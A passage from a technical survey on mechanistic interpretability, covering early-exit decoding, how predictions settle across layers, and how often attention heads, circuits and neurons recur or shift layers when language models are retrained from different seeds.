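*Early exit* puts settling to practical use. The model stops at an intermediate layer and outputs the prediction it has there, which saves the cost of the remaining layers. A typical rule computes some measure of confidence $c_\ell$, such as the probability of the top token, and stops at

$$\ell_{\text{exit}} = \min\{\ell : c_\ell \ge \lambda\},$$

where a higher threshold $\lambda$ makes the rule more cautious. According to *River-LLM* (2026), a method called CALM explored confidence measures suited to language models, while AdaInfer trains a classifier to predict the layer at which the result will match the last layer's.

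An early-exit rule stops the model at a layer where its prediction appears to have settled. A researcher can confirm that the prediction has settled (a saturation event) after running every layer, but an exit rule has to work without the later layers' output. It fails when an intermediate prediction has high confidence but a later layer would have changed it.

Checking whether a token can exit early also takes computation. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) estimates that in a model of 1.5 billion parameters, one unembedding takes about as much computation as five layers, so a rule that unembeds after every layer could use more computation than it saves. A token that exits early also has no internal states in the skipped layers for later tokens to attend to, so the system has to substitute something for them. Results from Csordás and colleagues suggest that this substitution should do limited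 harm if the skipped layers are in the second half of the model.

Recent measurements show little to gain from one kind of early exit. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) stopped the model once a layer's similarity to the final layer passed a threshold. This gave the exit rule an unrealistic advantage, because it used the final layer in advance. For each model, they looked for the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about 5 points, on 100 questions from MMLU and 100 from GSM8K.

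| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Even these small savings changed some answers. On MMLU, gpt-oss-20B's accuracy fell from 74 to 69 per cent, so at least 5 of the 100 answers changed. More may have changed, since early answers that were right where the full model was wrong would have offset some of the losses. *One Size Does Not Fit All* therefore separates agreement with the full model from correctness. It also uses a looser test, which accepts an early token if it is in the full model's *nucleus*, the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level.

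Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models leave less room for early exit, but there are exceptions. Gpt-oss-20B skipped more layers than the much older Llama2-7B, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better than Qwen2-7B.

They describe their figures as an upper bound, but the bound applies only to rules based on similarity. In these tests the models always output the top token, so a rule given the saturation layer in advance could stop there and produce the same token at that position. Hu found that about two-thirds of tokens from Llama-3.1-8B settle before the last quarter of the layers. That would allow a much larger saving than the 0.18 per cent in the table, although Hu used a slightly different model and its text was repetitive.

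### The same top token with a different distribution

The low figures partly reflect how much the probabilities can change after the top token has settled. Suppose an intermediate prediction gives three tokens 40, 35 and 25 per cent, and the final prediction gives them 90, 6 and 4. If the model always outputs the top token, the later layers don't change its output at this position. But if it picks a token at random according to the probabilities, as text generators often do, the later layers reduce the chance of getting one of the other two from 60 to 10 per cent.

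Training also rewards these later layers for adjusting probabilities even when the ranking is already right. The training loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the top token is the one that follows, its loss falls from 1.32 to 0.15 bits between the two predictions.

Wei and colleagues found models in which a layer could resemble the final layer in its top-ranked tokens but not in its logits, or the reverse. In Qwen2-7B, the ten highest-ranked tokens increasingly overlapped with the final ten, but the similarity of the logits remained low or negative through most of the network. In gpt-oss-20B, the logits were similar to the final ones throughout, but the membership of the top ten fluctuated because small differences between close competitors were enough to change the ranking. This may explain why gpt-oss-20B settles on its top token so late in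 Hu's measurements yet skipped the most layers in the similarity test.

### Training every layer to predict

Ordinary training rewards only the final prediction. *Tracing Representation Progression*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, tests what happens when training rewards the intermediate ones too. Its method, *aligned training*, applies the model's final classifier after every layer and minimises the average loss:

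$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{CE}(W h_\ell, y),$$

where $W$ is the shared classifier, $y$ is the correct answer and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Ordinary training uses only the term for $\ell = L$.

The researchers fine-tuned an image classifier, DeiT-S, in both ways on a collection of small photographs. With aligned training, intermediate states were more similar to the final one, more saturation events happened in early layers, and accuracy rose at every layer. They also applied aligned training to the language models BERT and GPT-2. When used for early exit, the models performed about as well as designs with a separate classifier for each exit.

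The new loss trains the model to produce something close to this steady rise in accuracy, so the rise does not show that ordinary models work this way. It does show that the architecture alone does not determine the settling depth, because the same network can settle earlier, and in a more regular order, when the training objective changes.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect steady convergence under ordinary training. It assumes that a transformer trained with weight decay moves its states along a shortest path from input to output, and proves that similarity to the final state then increases at every layer. Additive updates can produce such a rise without that assumption. The paper then argues that greater similarity implies a higher probability for the predicted answer, so an input classified correctly at one layer is also classified correctly at later layers. The experiments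 with switched labels show that this can fail in language models, and the paper acknowledges that real networks may not satisfy the assumption for some inputs.

Results from Csordás and colleagues also suggest that the training objective affects how a model uses its depth. They trained small transformers on mathematics problems, either to predict both the question and the answer or to predict only the answer. The models trained to predict only the answer used more of their layers when processing it, perhaps because they devoted less capacity to representing many possible questions. This comparison is based on four example problems.

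## When circuits in two trained models count as the same

Changing the training objective can change how a model uses its depth. Retraining with a new random seed is a smaller change. Researchers need a way to recognise the same circuit in both models before they can tell whether the new seed moved it to another layer.

### Head numbers and layer numbers

Researchers label an attention head by its layer and its number within that layer, so head 4.6 is head 6 of layer 4. The number within the layer is arbitrary, because the layer adds up the outputs of its heads and the order of addition doesn't matter. If someone swaps all the weights of heads 1 and 2, the model still computes the same output for every text. The heads in a layer of 12 can be ordered in about 479 million ways. Every head in a layer normally starts with weights drawn from the same random distribution, so if retraining produces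 the same kind of head in the same layer, it is equally likely to have any of the 12 numbers.

The layer number matters because each layer works on the residual stream left by the previous layers, so swapping two layers generally changes the output. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a head's number within its layer is meaningful only in a few modified architectures. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott gives the example of a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in a small model, numbered 1 and 2 in layer 4. There is basically no reason to expect the heads to have the same numbers after retraining, but it makes sense to ask whether they appear in layer 4 again.

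Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, match heads by their attention weights and ignore how the heads are numbered. They give the same prompts to models from two training runs, then measure the cosine similarity between each head's attention weights in one model and those of every head in the same layer of the other. A head's score is its similarity to the best match. Attention weights are convenient to compare because they refer to positions in the text, which are the same for both models. But two heads in the first model can match the same head in the second, and heads with similar attention can have different effects because a head's value and output matrices determine what it copies.

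### Strong and weak universality

In interpretability research, *universality* is the hypothesis that models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions. Under *strong universality*, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under *weak universality*, models follow common principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

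One of their tasks was addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112 like the hours on a clock. A network can solve it with rotations. For some whole number $k$, it represents $a$ and $b$ as rotations by $2\pi ka/113$ and $2\pi kb/113$, combines them, and gives each possible answer $c$ a logit proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

This is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Any $k$ from 1 to 56 works, and a network can use several at once, so two networks can run the same algorithm with different values of $k$.

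Chughtai and colleagues generalised the algorithm to other mathematical groups, where other matrices take the place of rotations. They found it in every network they examined, across seven groups and two architectures. But in 50 runs on the permutations of five objects, which kinds of matrices a network learned, and how many, varied with the seed. They conclude that the evidence supports weak but not strong universality. Their main networks had only one hidden layer, so the result shows that a seed can change the details of an algorithm but doesn't test whether it can change the layer.

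### Five axes of correspondence

Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in two models can correspond. The table applies them to the induction circuit.

| Axis | What the two circuits have in common | Induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job | Heads in many models pass the same behavioural tests |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | Heads form after a few billion tokens |
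| Positional | They occupy the same layer or relative depth | Heads tend to sit at similar relative depths |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | An induction head uses the output of an earlier previous-token head |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of weight or activation space | Trott knows of no test |

Trott considers induction heads promising candidates for generalisation because they meet the first four criteria. The positional evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because he takes it from Olsson and colleagues, who trained each of their models only once. The relational criterion is met partly by definition, since a researcher who counts only circuits with a previous-token head will find one in every circuit counted. GPT-2's other version of the circuit, in which the earlier head copies a position, does the same job but has a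 different relational structure.

Trott considers the objection that function alone is enough to identify a circuit. He agrees that function is the minimum standard, and probably the only strictly necessary one, for saying that two circuits implement the same function. He replies that the other axes describe further similarities and differences. For example, if two circuits do the same job but form at different times, researchers may be able to link the delay to another difference between the models. Agreement on several axes also makes a shared mechanism more plausible. Trott draws a comparison with evolution, where different systems often achieve the same goal in different ways.

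To test whether retraining moves a circuit, we need a definition of "the same circuit" that leaves out position. If two circuits had to be in the same layer to count as the same, no circuit could ever move. Function alone may be too loose a criterion, because two different algorithms with the same output would count as one circuit. A workable definition combines function with relational structure, and the layer is measured separately. Trott also measures position separately, and he found that previous-token heads in retrained Pythia models were more consistent in when they formed than in where they formed.

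*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets. A model trained from one additional seed reached comparable accuracy on brackets far apart, but its specialised attention was in layer 0 instead of layer 1. The paper calls this a qualitatively different circuit, but it could also be the same mechanism one layer earlier. Accuracy and location alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, which is why relational structure matters.

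### How many positions the architecture allows

If the previous-token head is in layer $i$ of a model with $L$ layers, the induction head can be in any of the $L-i$ later layers. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$(L-1)+(L-2)+\dots+1 = \frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

pairs of layers. As a baseline for comparing two runs, suppose that each run has exactly one induction circuit and that every pair is equally likely. The runs would then agree by chance this often:

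| Layers | Possible pairs | Same pair in both runs | Induction head in the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 33% | 56% |
| 6 | 15 | 6.7% | 24% |
| 12 | 66 | 1.5% | 12% |

The last column is higher because several pairs share the same induction layer. In a three-layer model, two runs would put the induction head in the same layer more than half the time even if all pairs were equally likely, so agreement is weak evidence that training favors a particular layer. Frequent agreement in a 12-layer model would be much harder to explain by chance. Models with several induction heads would be more likely to match by chance, so they would need a higher baseline.

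Longer circuits have more possible positions. A chain of four heads, where each head after the first needs the previous one's output, can occupy any of 495 combinations of layers in a 12-layer model.

### One algorithm with changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the components that carry it out change, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured task performance in models with up to 12 billion. The four tasks were choosing a pronoun to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, completing a range of years with a later year, and *indirect object identification* (IOI). In IOI, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink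 to" and should predict "Mary".

Individual heads in Pythia-160M changed roles during training. Head 4.6 became a *name-mover head*, which attends to the correct name and copies it, after about 4 billion tokens, but suddenly stopped doing so at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main *successor head*, which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 showed more of it, so the behaviour moved six layers later within a single training run.

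To test whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads towards the other name. The name-mover heads then copy that name, while *copy suppression heads* lower the logit of the repeated one. For each step, the researchers used path patching, which changes a component's output only along a chosen route through the model, and calculated

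$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads assigned to the step}}{\text{effect of ablating all components that could affect it}}.$$

The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles. The researchers checked this at every later checkpoint of Pythia-160M and at about a third of the checkpoints of larger models.

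They selected the heads for each role again at every checkpoint, so the test shows that some heads continued to perform each step, but not necessarily the same ones. This is the right test for a definition based on function and relations. However, at some steps up to about half of the effect came from other components, which could have changed. The circuits also differed in detail between models. Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, although larger models did, and copy suppression heads helped performance in Pythia models but hurt it in the original GPT-2 circuit.

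The study covers simple tasks in one family of models. It also compares checkpoints within training runs, where each checkpoint starts from the weights of the previous one. Circuits could differ more between runs from different seeds, which don't share weights in this way.

A later experiment on the word-copying task supports the same conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections shared by the circuits for all five input conditions. These connections gave the correct word 72 to 107 per cent of the probability that the full circuit gave it, and their predictions converged no later than the full circuit's. The conditions differed in input, not training, so the result supports a common mechanism within each model but does not test the effect of retraining.

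### Different circuits from one model

Trott also discusses the objection that automated tools make generalisation unnecessary, because researchers could search every new model for its circuits. He replies that they would still need a theory to describe how the results differ. A further practical difficulty is that automated methods can return different circuits for the same model.

Tigges and colleagues used one such method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It estimates how much the model's performance would change if a connection between two components (an edge) carried information from a corrupted prompt. Testing every edge separately would be slow, so the method estimates the effects from gradients averaged over several steps between the corrupted and the normal prompt. The edges with the largest estimated effects form the circuit.

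Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the results are. They ran EAP-IG repeatedly on fixed models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and measured the overlap between the resulting sets of edges with the Jaccard index:

$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}.$$

Two circuits of 20 edges each, with 16 in common, have an index of 16/24, or 0.67. The error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different prediction from the full model.

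| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the original set | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generating new sets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. The sets of prompts also seem to have differed in some other way, since Llama-3.2-1B's circuits on the IOI task had an error of 0.66 with resampled prompts but only 0.15 with newly generated ones. The figure of 0.561 therefore probably reflects more than sampling noise.

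The averages also combine very different cases. With resampled prompts, overlap on the IOI task was 0.67 in GPT-2 small but 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-2 had an overlap of 1.00 on subject–verb agreement, where its circuit was a single edge.

The method's settings mattered too. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model. For the IOI task, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and their overlap with a representative circuit ranged from 0.071 to 1. All seven had an error of at least 0.69, so none reproduced the model's behaviour well. Méloux and colleagues accepted the first set of edges that connected input to output, whereas Tigges and colleagues required a circuit to achieve at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance. Tigges and colleagues' circuits may therefore be more stable than these figures suggest.

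Some circuit searches give much more consistent results than others. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search for a circuit that distinguishes living things from objects, using three search seeds and different subsets of the prompts. The overlap between circuits of the same size was generally between 0.8 and 1.0. In the three smallest models in the word-copying study, 87 to 89 per cent of the edges specific to one input condition appeared in only one of three repeated searches. When an edge appears in one circuit but not another, the difference may therefore be due more to the search than to the model.

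High overlap can be misleading as well. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested six tasks, from addition to science questions, on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10 per cent of attention heads and MLPs. A task's circuit was the set of components selected in at least half the examples. With EAP-IG scores, the circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of the components selected for a single example. When they repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons, the figure was only 3.9 per cent.

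The consistent circuits were not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Changing the method used to find a circuit altered it more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, but circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 when one came from EAP-IG and the other from relevance patching, which uses a different signal in place of the gradient. That is still more than the overlap of about 0.05 expected between two random sets that each contain a tenth of the components.

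MLPs account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLPs. This could distort a comparison between training runs, because each layer has only one MLP. If two runs both rely on the MLP in layer 3 for general processing, that MLP counts as a match in position even if the circuits for the task itself are in different layers.

### Comparing two training runs

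To compare circuits across seeds, researchers need to identify the heads by what they do and then compare their layers. Overlap between head labels is not a useful measure. Suppose two runs of a model with 12 heads per layer each have an induction circuit with one head in each of the same two layers. Both head numbers would match across the runs by chance in only 1 of 144 cases.

The circuit search should use the same prompts, method and settings for both runs, and require a minimum level of performance from the circuit. Both models should also have had the same amount of training. Li and Subramani found that components in OLMo-2-1B recurred most consistently across examples within the first 32 billion tokens of training. Tigges and colleagues saw heads change roles during a training run.

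Repeating the circuit search on each model shows how much disagreement comes from the search method. If repeated searches of one model place a circuit in different layers 20 per cent of the time, a similar rate of disagreement between two training runs is no evidence that retraining moved the circuit. Circuits for unrelated tasks provide a second baseline, because circuits from two training runs can overlap by using the same general-purpose components.

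Random controls also need repeating. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared removing induction heads with removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, the original random control gave 36 per cent, but eight further random selections averaged 8 per cent.

A threshold can also make a circuit seem to have moved between layers. Suppose the search finds an induction head in layer 5 of one run and layer 8 of another. Both runs might have suitable heads in both layers, but only the layer 5 head scores just above the threshold in the first run, and only the layer 8 head does in the second. Researchers can check this by testing layer 8 in the first run and layer 5 in the second, and by reporting the scores for every layer instead of only the one that passed.

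## How often the same circuit sits in a different layer after retraining

No one seems to have recorded which layers a complete circuit forms in across many training runs of a language model. The closest evidence is about single attention heads. Two studies located one kind of head in nine runs of the same small model. Another study matched every head across more than a thousand models but did not identify what each head does.

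### Nine runs of a six-layer model

Both small studies use Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads each and is the smallest model in the PolyPythias collection. They examine the nine runs that van der Wal and colleagues added to the original run.

Van der Wal and colleagues did not look for circuits in these runs, but they did check whether linguistic information developed in the same way. For tasks such as identifying a word's part of speech, they trained a probe on a weighted sum of the layers,

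$$h(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell\, h_\ell(x),$$

and let training choose the weights $\alpha_\ell$. The results were similar across seeds. However, a probe of this kind cannot show whether the information moved. If it was in layer 3 of one run and layer 4 of another, training would put more weight on the right layer each time, and the probe would score the same.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. They used pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", where one word, the cue, shows whether "lamb" means the meat or the animal. They measured each head's average attention from the ambiguous noun to the cue. In the original Pythia-14M, the head with the highest average, 76 per cent, was in layer 3 (counting from 1).

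They then took the same measurement in the nine new runs. The head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in roughly half of them and in layer 4 in the others. Whichever layer the head was in, its attention to the cue rose most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Trott measured attention to the previous token instead, using ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head's score is

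$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} \alpha_{i,i-1},$$

where $\alpha_{i,i-1}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to the position before it. A head that attends only to the previous token scores 1. One that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it scores about 0.21 on a ten-token sentence.

In Pythia-14M, the highest-scoring heads again tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. The timing was much more consistent. Trott tested nine runs at each of four sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and strong attention to the previous token emerged at around step 1,000 in all 36 models. A single curve relating a model's highest score to the training step explained 95 per cent of the variation across all runs and sizes.

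### Two studies of possibly the same heads

The two results may describe the same heads, in which case they are not independent confirmation. In Rivière and Trott's main set of sentences, the cue always comes immediately before the noun, so any previous-token head attends to it. When they separated the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the strongest head in the original model attended mainly to "of", as a previous-token head would. A second head in layer 3 still attended to "friendly". However, the strongest head gave cues somewhat more attention than it gave preceding tokens in general, so it may be partly specialised.

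Both studies also use the same nine runs, so their agreement adds little to what either shows alone. If chance put the head in layer 4 in unusually many of these runs, both studies would find it there.

The evidence from the nine runs consists of attention patterns. Rivière and Trott tested what the heads contribute in only two models, the original Pythia-14M and the original Pythia-410M. In the smaller model, they set the query and key weights of the two layer-3 heads to zero, separately and together, which stopped the heads from attending selectively. They scored each model by how well the distances between its representations of a word predicted people's ratings of how closely the word's meanings were related. Averaged over training, disabling these heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the intact model's score than disabling other heads in the same layer. This shows that the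 heads matter in one model, but a layer-4 head with the same attention pattern in another run could still copy different information.

The layer also depends on how one scores the heads. Trott repeated his analysis using the ratio of a head's attention to the previous token to its attention to the current token. He got essentially the same results for timing but different results for position. For example, a head in layer 3 might give 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token and 30 per cent to the current one, while a head in layer 4 gives them 50 and 5 per cent. The head in layer 3 scores higher on attention to the previous token alone, but the head in layer 4 scores higher on the ratio.

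Recording only the strongest head has the same weakness as a threshold. If a run has heads of nearly equal strength in layers 3 and 4, a slight difference determines which layer is recorded.

The studies cannot show whether the head appears in a different layer because of the initial weights or the batches. Rivière and Trott describe the runs as training on an identical sequence of batches from different initial weights, but in PolyPythias the seed changes both.

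### From nine runs to a frequency

Rivière and Trott do not give the exact split, but roughly half of nine runs probably means four with the head in one layer and five with it in the other. The calculations below assume this split and come from neither study.

The nine runs form 36 pairs. In $4 \times 5 = 20$ of them, or 56 per cent, one run comes from the group of four and the other from the group of five, so the head is in different layers. Two runs of this model are therefore about as likely to have this head in different layers as in the same layer.

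The estimate is imprecise because nine is a small sample. If a share $p$ of all possible runs would put the head in layer 4 and the rest would put it in layer 3, two new runs disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p),$$

which cannot exceed 50 per cent. The observed 56 per cent is above this limit only because the sample is small. If five of the nine runs have the head in layer 4, the 95 per cent confidence interval for $p$ extends from about 21 to 86 per cent. The corresponding rates of disagreement lie between about 24 and 50 per cent. A researcher who finds the head in one run of Pythia-14M should therefore expect a second run to put it in the other layer between a quarter and half of the time.

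Even so, the head's position is far from random. If each run were equally likely to place it in any of the six layers, two runs would disagree 83 per cent of the time, and all nine would fall within two neighbouring layers only about once in 4,000 such experiments. A previous-token head in the last layer could not pass its output to an induction head, so a fairer baseline might leave that layer out, but the chance would still be only about 1 in 950. Training strongly favours the middle of this model, and a new seed moves the head by at most one layer.

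Pythia-14M has only six layers, so a difference of one layer is a large share of its depth. Layers 3 and 4 are at relative depths of 0.50 and 0.67, and the same gap in a 24-layer model would be four layers. The Pythia-14M runs cannot show whether a circuit's position in larger models varies by a fixed number of layers or by a fixed share of depth.

This frequency also covers only half of an induction circuit, because neither study located the induction heads in the nine runs. An induction head must be in a later layer than the previous-token head it uses, so it could be in layer 4, 5 or 6 if that head is in layer 3, but only in layer 5 or 6 if that head is in layer 4. An induction head in layer 5 could therefore stay there when the previous-token head moves, or move too. The whole circuit does change position in a much simpler setting. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive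 Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes three-layer models with one head per layer, where the initial weights influence which of the three possible pairs of layers becomes the induction circuit.

### Matching every head in 1,210 models

Bali and colleagues studied far more runs in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained 1,210 GPT-like models from scratch, covering 26 designs. Twenty-four of the designs are the combinations of three depths (2, 4 or 8 layers), two numbers of heads per layer (8 or 16), the presence or absence of MLPs, and two training algorithms. They trained each of these 50 times, using 2 billion tokens per run. The other two designs are GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with each training algorithm. They trained each of these 5 times, using 9 billion tokens per run.

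The researchers gave every model the same 100 prompts, which they had generated with ChatGPT. Let $\bar{s}(h,g)$ be the cosine similarity between the attention weights of heads $h$ and $g$, averaged over these prompts. The stability of a head $h$ in layer $\ell$ of a reference run $m$ is its similarity to the best match in each other run, averaged over those runs:

$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\; \max_{g \,\in\, \text{layer } \ell \text{ of run } n} \bar{s}(h,g),$$

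where $N$ is the number of runs. A score of 1 means that every other run has a head in that layer with the same attention pattern.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer and MLPs, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again near the output. Deeper models generally showed this dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was at a relative depth between about 0.4 and 0.8. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Each of these profiles uses one run as the reference, so a different reference run might give somewhat different values.

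A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token of the text. Both attend to the first token at the first two positions, and they attend to different tokens at every later position. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine similarity is $2/n$, which is 0.40 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but part of the fall may come from the measure itself.

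Within a single model, heads in the same layer were more alike in the early and late layers than in the middle layers. If all the heads in a layer are similar, almost any of them is a good match for a head in another run. High scores in the early layers may therefore partly reflect that similarity, rather than each head forming again in the same place.

The heads that are less stable between runs seem to include some that matter to the model's performance. The researchers removed heads one at a time and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. In later layers, removing a less stable head tended to raise perplexity relatively more, though the correlations were small and noisy.

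### Heads that move and heads that change

A low stability score can mean that the other run has the same head in a different layer, or that it has no such head. Bali and colleagues repeated the matching but let each head match any head in any layer of the other model. The middle layers' scores rose only slightly, and the dip remained. If the heads had merely changed layers, the scores would have returned close to 1. The researchers attribute even the small rise to the larger number of candidates.

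Relocation explains little of the instability, because for most low-scoring heads, no layer of the other model contains a head with the same attention pattern. The missing head's function may still exist in another form, for example divided between two heads, but this method would not detect it.

This can be compatible with the results from Pythia-14M, where the head is in a different layer in about half of all pairs of runs. Bali and colleagues report averages over all the heads in a layer, and one moving head has little effect on such an average. Suppose a layer has eight heads, and one of them moves to the next layer in half of the other runs. Its best match in the original layer scores 0.6 when it has moved and 1 otherwise. Its stability is then 0.8 if the match must come from the same layer and 1 if it can come from any layer. Removing the restriction raises the layer's average by only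 $0.2/8 = 0.025$.

The researchers also recorded the layer of each best match, and most were in the same layer or one close to it. Matches for heads in the middle layers were more spread out, with a substantial share in neighbouring layers. This is consistent with the one-layer shift in Pythia-14M.

However, these matches do not show how often a head moves to a different layer, because every head has a best match, even if it is a poor one. If the best candidate scores 0.70 in the original layer and 0.71 in the next one, the comparison assigns the head to the next layer, although neither candidate is clearly the same head. Bali and colleagues also do not report the overall share of matches that came from a different layer.

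They also mapped heads from different designs by the structure of their outputs, and the heads grouped by relative depth. A head halfway up a four-layer model tends to have more in common with heads halfway up an eight-layer model than with heads near the input or output. This supports a loose link between position and function, but the two-dimensional map is too coarse to separate layer 5 from layer 6.

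### The training algorithm

Instability depends partly on how researchers train the model. Bali and colleagues noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in 25 of the 26 designs. Eight of those designs have only two layers, where a correlation can only be 1 or −1, so they provide almost no evidence. In the eight-layer designs, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.84.

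This led them to compare Adam, a widely used algorithm for updating weights, with AdamW, a version that adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With AdamW, heads were clearly more stable across runs in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs. The gain was small in the shallow models with MLPs. Perplexity on new text usually stayed nearly the same.

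Weight decay reduced the drop in stability in the deeper models, but the least stable layers were still in the middle. The rate of instability therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the architecture. Two laboratories that each train an eight-layer model on the same text can expect more similar heads if both use AdamW than if both use Adam. The researchers did not systematically vary the other training settings, which may also matter.

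### The residual stream

Bali and colleagues also compared the runs' residual streams after the attention part of each layer. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA) because the stream's coordinates differ from one run to the next. CKA compares how two models arrange the same inputs. If both models place prompts 1 and 2 close together and prompt 3 far away, CKA is high even if the individual numbers in the two streams are unrelated.

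By this measure, the residual stream was consistently more stable than the attention heads, and the training algorithm made no major difference. The researchers suggest that this stability explains why separately trained models behave alike even when their heads attend differently. Two sets of heads could write similar information into the stream in different ways.

The two scores measure different things, so subtracting an average attention similarity of 0.7 from a CKA of 0.9 does not measure how much more stable the stream is. The stream at every position also contains the current token's embedding. All runs process the same tokens, so their streams would have something in common even if their heads did entirely different things.

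If the residual stream is more stable between runs than the heads are, intermediate predictions may be too. But Bali and colleagues did not read predictions from the stream, so their result does not show whether a prediction settles at the same depth after retraining.

### Neurons that recur

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared the MLP neurons of GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They correlated each neuron's activity over 100 million tokens with that of every neuron in the other models. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models.

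The comparison included every possible pair of neurons, so it would still have matched a neuron that had only changed layers. As with the attention heads, relocation cannot explain why most neurons have no close match. The other 95 per cent or more do not necessarily do something unique to their run, because two models can represent the same information with different combinations of neurons, and a comparison of single neurons would miss this.

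The few universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Some made particular tokens more or less likely, some changed how certain the prediction was, and others switched off attention heads. A follow-up study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), examined five GPT-2 models at successive points in training. Universal neurons appeared early and grew steadily in number, especially in deeper layers, and over 80 per cent of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly raised the models' loss, and removing those in the first layer had a disproportionately large effect.

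### Four runs with only one possible position

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares four runs of a model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads each, and no MLPs. The runs differed in initial weights and training data order. For each token in its context, the researchers calculated one number per head. Roughly, this number measures whether small changes to the head's weights that make the model worse overall also make that token less likely. If they do, the head probably helps predict the token. The researchers used the 16 numbers for each token to place thousands of tokens on a two-dimensional map.

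The four maps were very similar. Tokens of the same kind, such as word endings, numbers or repeats of an earlier phrase, tended to appear in the same regions of each map. But the runs used different heads for tasks such as induction. Wang and colleagues conclude that which head performs which task depends on the run, while the overall organisation results partly from the architecture and the data.

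The maps may look alike partly because a single direction dominates in every run. In the run studied most closely, one direction in which all the heads respond together accounted for 95 per cent of the variation at the end of training. Maps dominated by one direction will be long and thin even if the models differ in other ways. The arrangement of the different kinds of token within that shape is better evidence of a common organisation.

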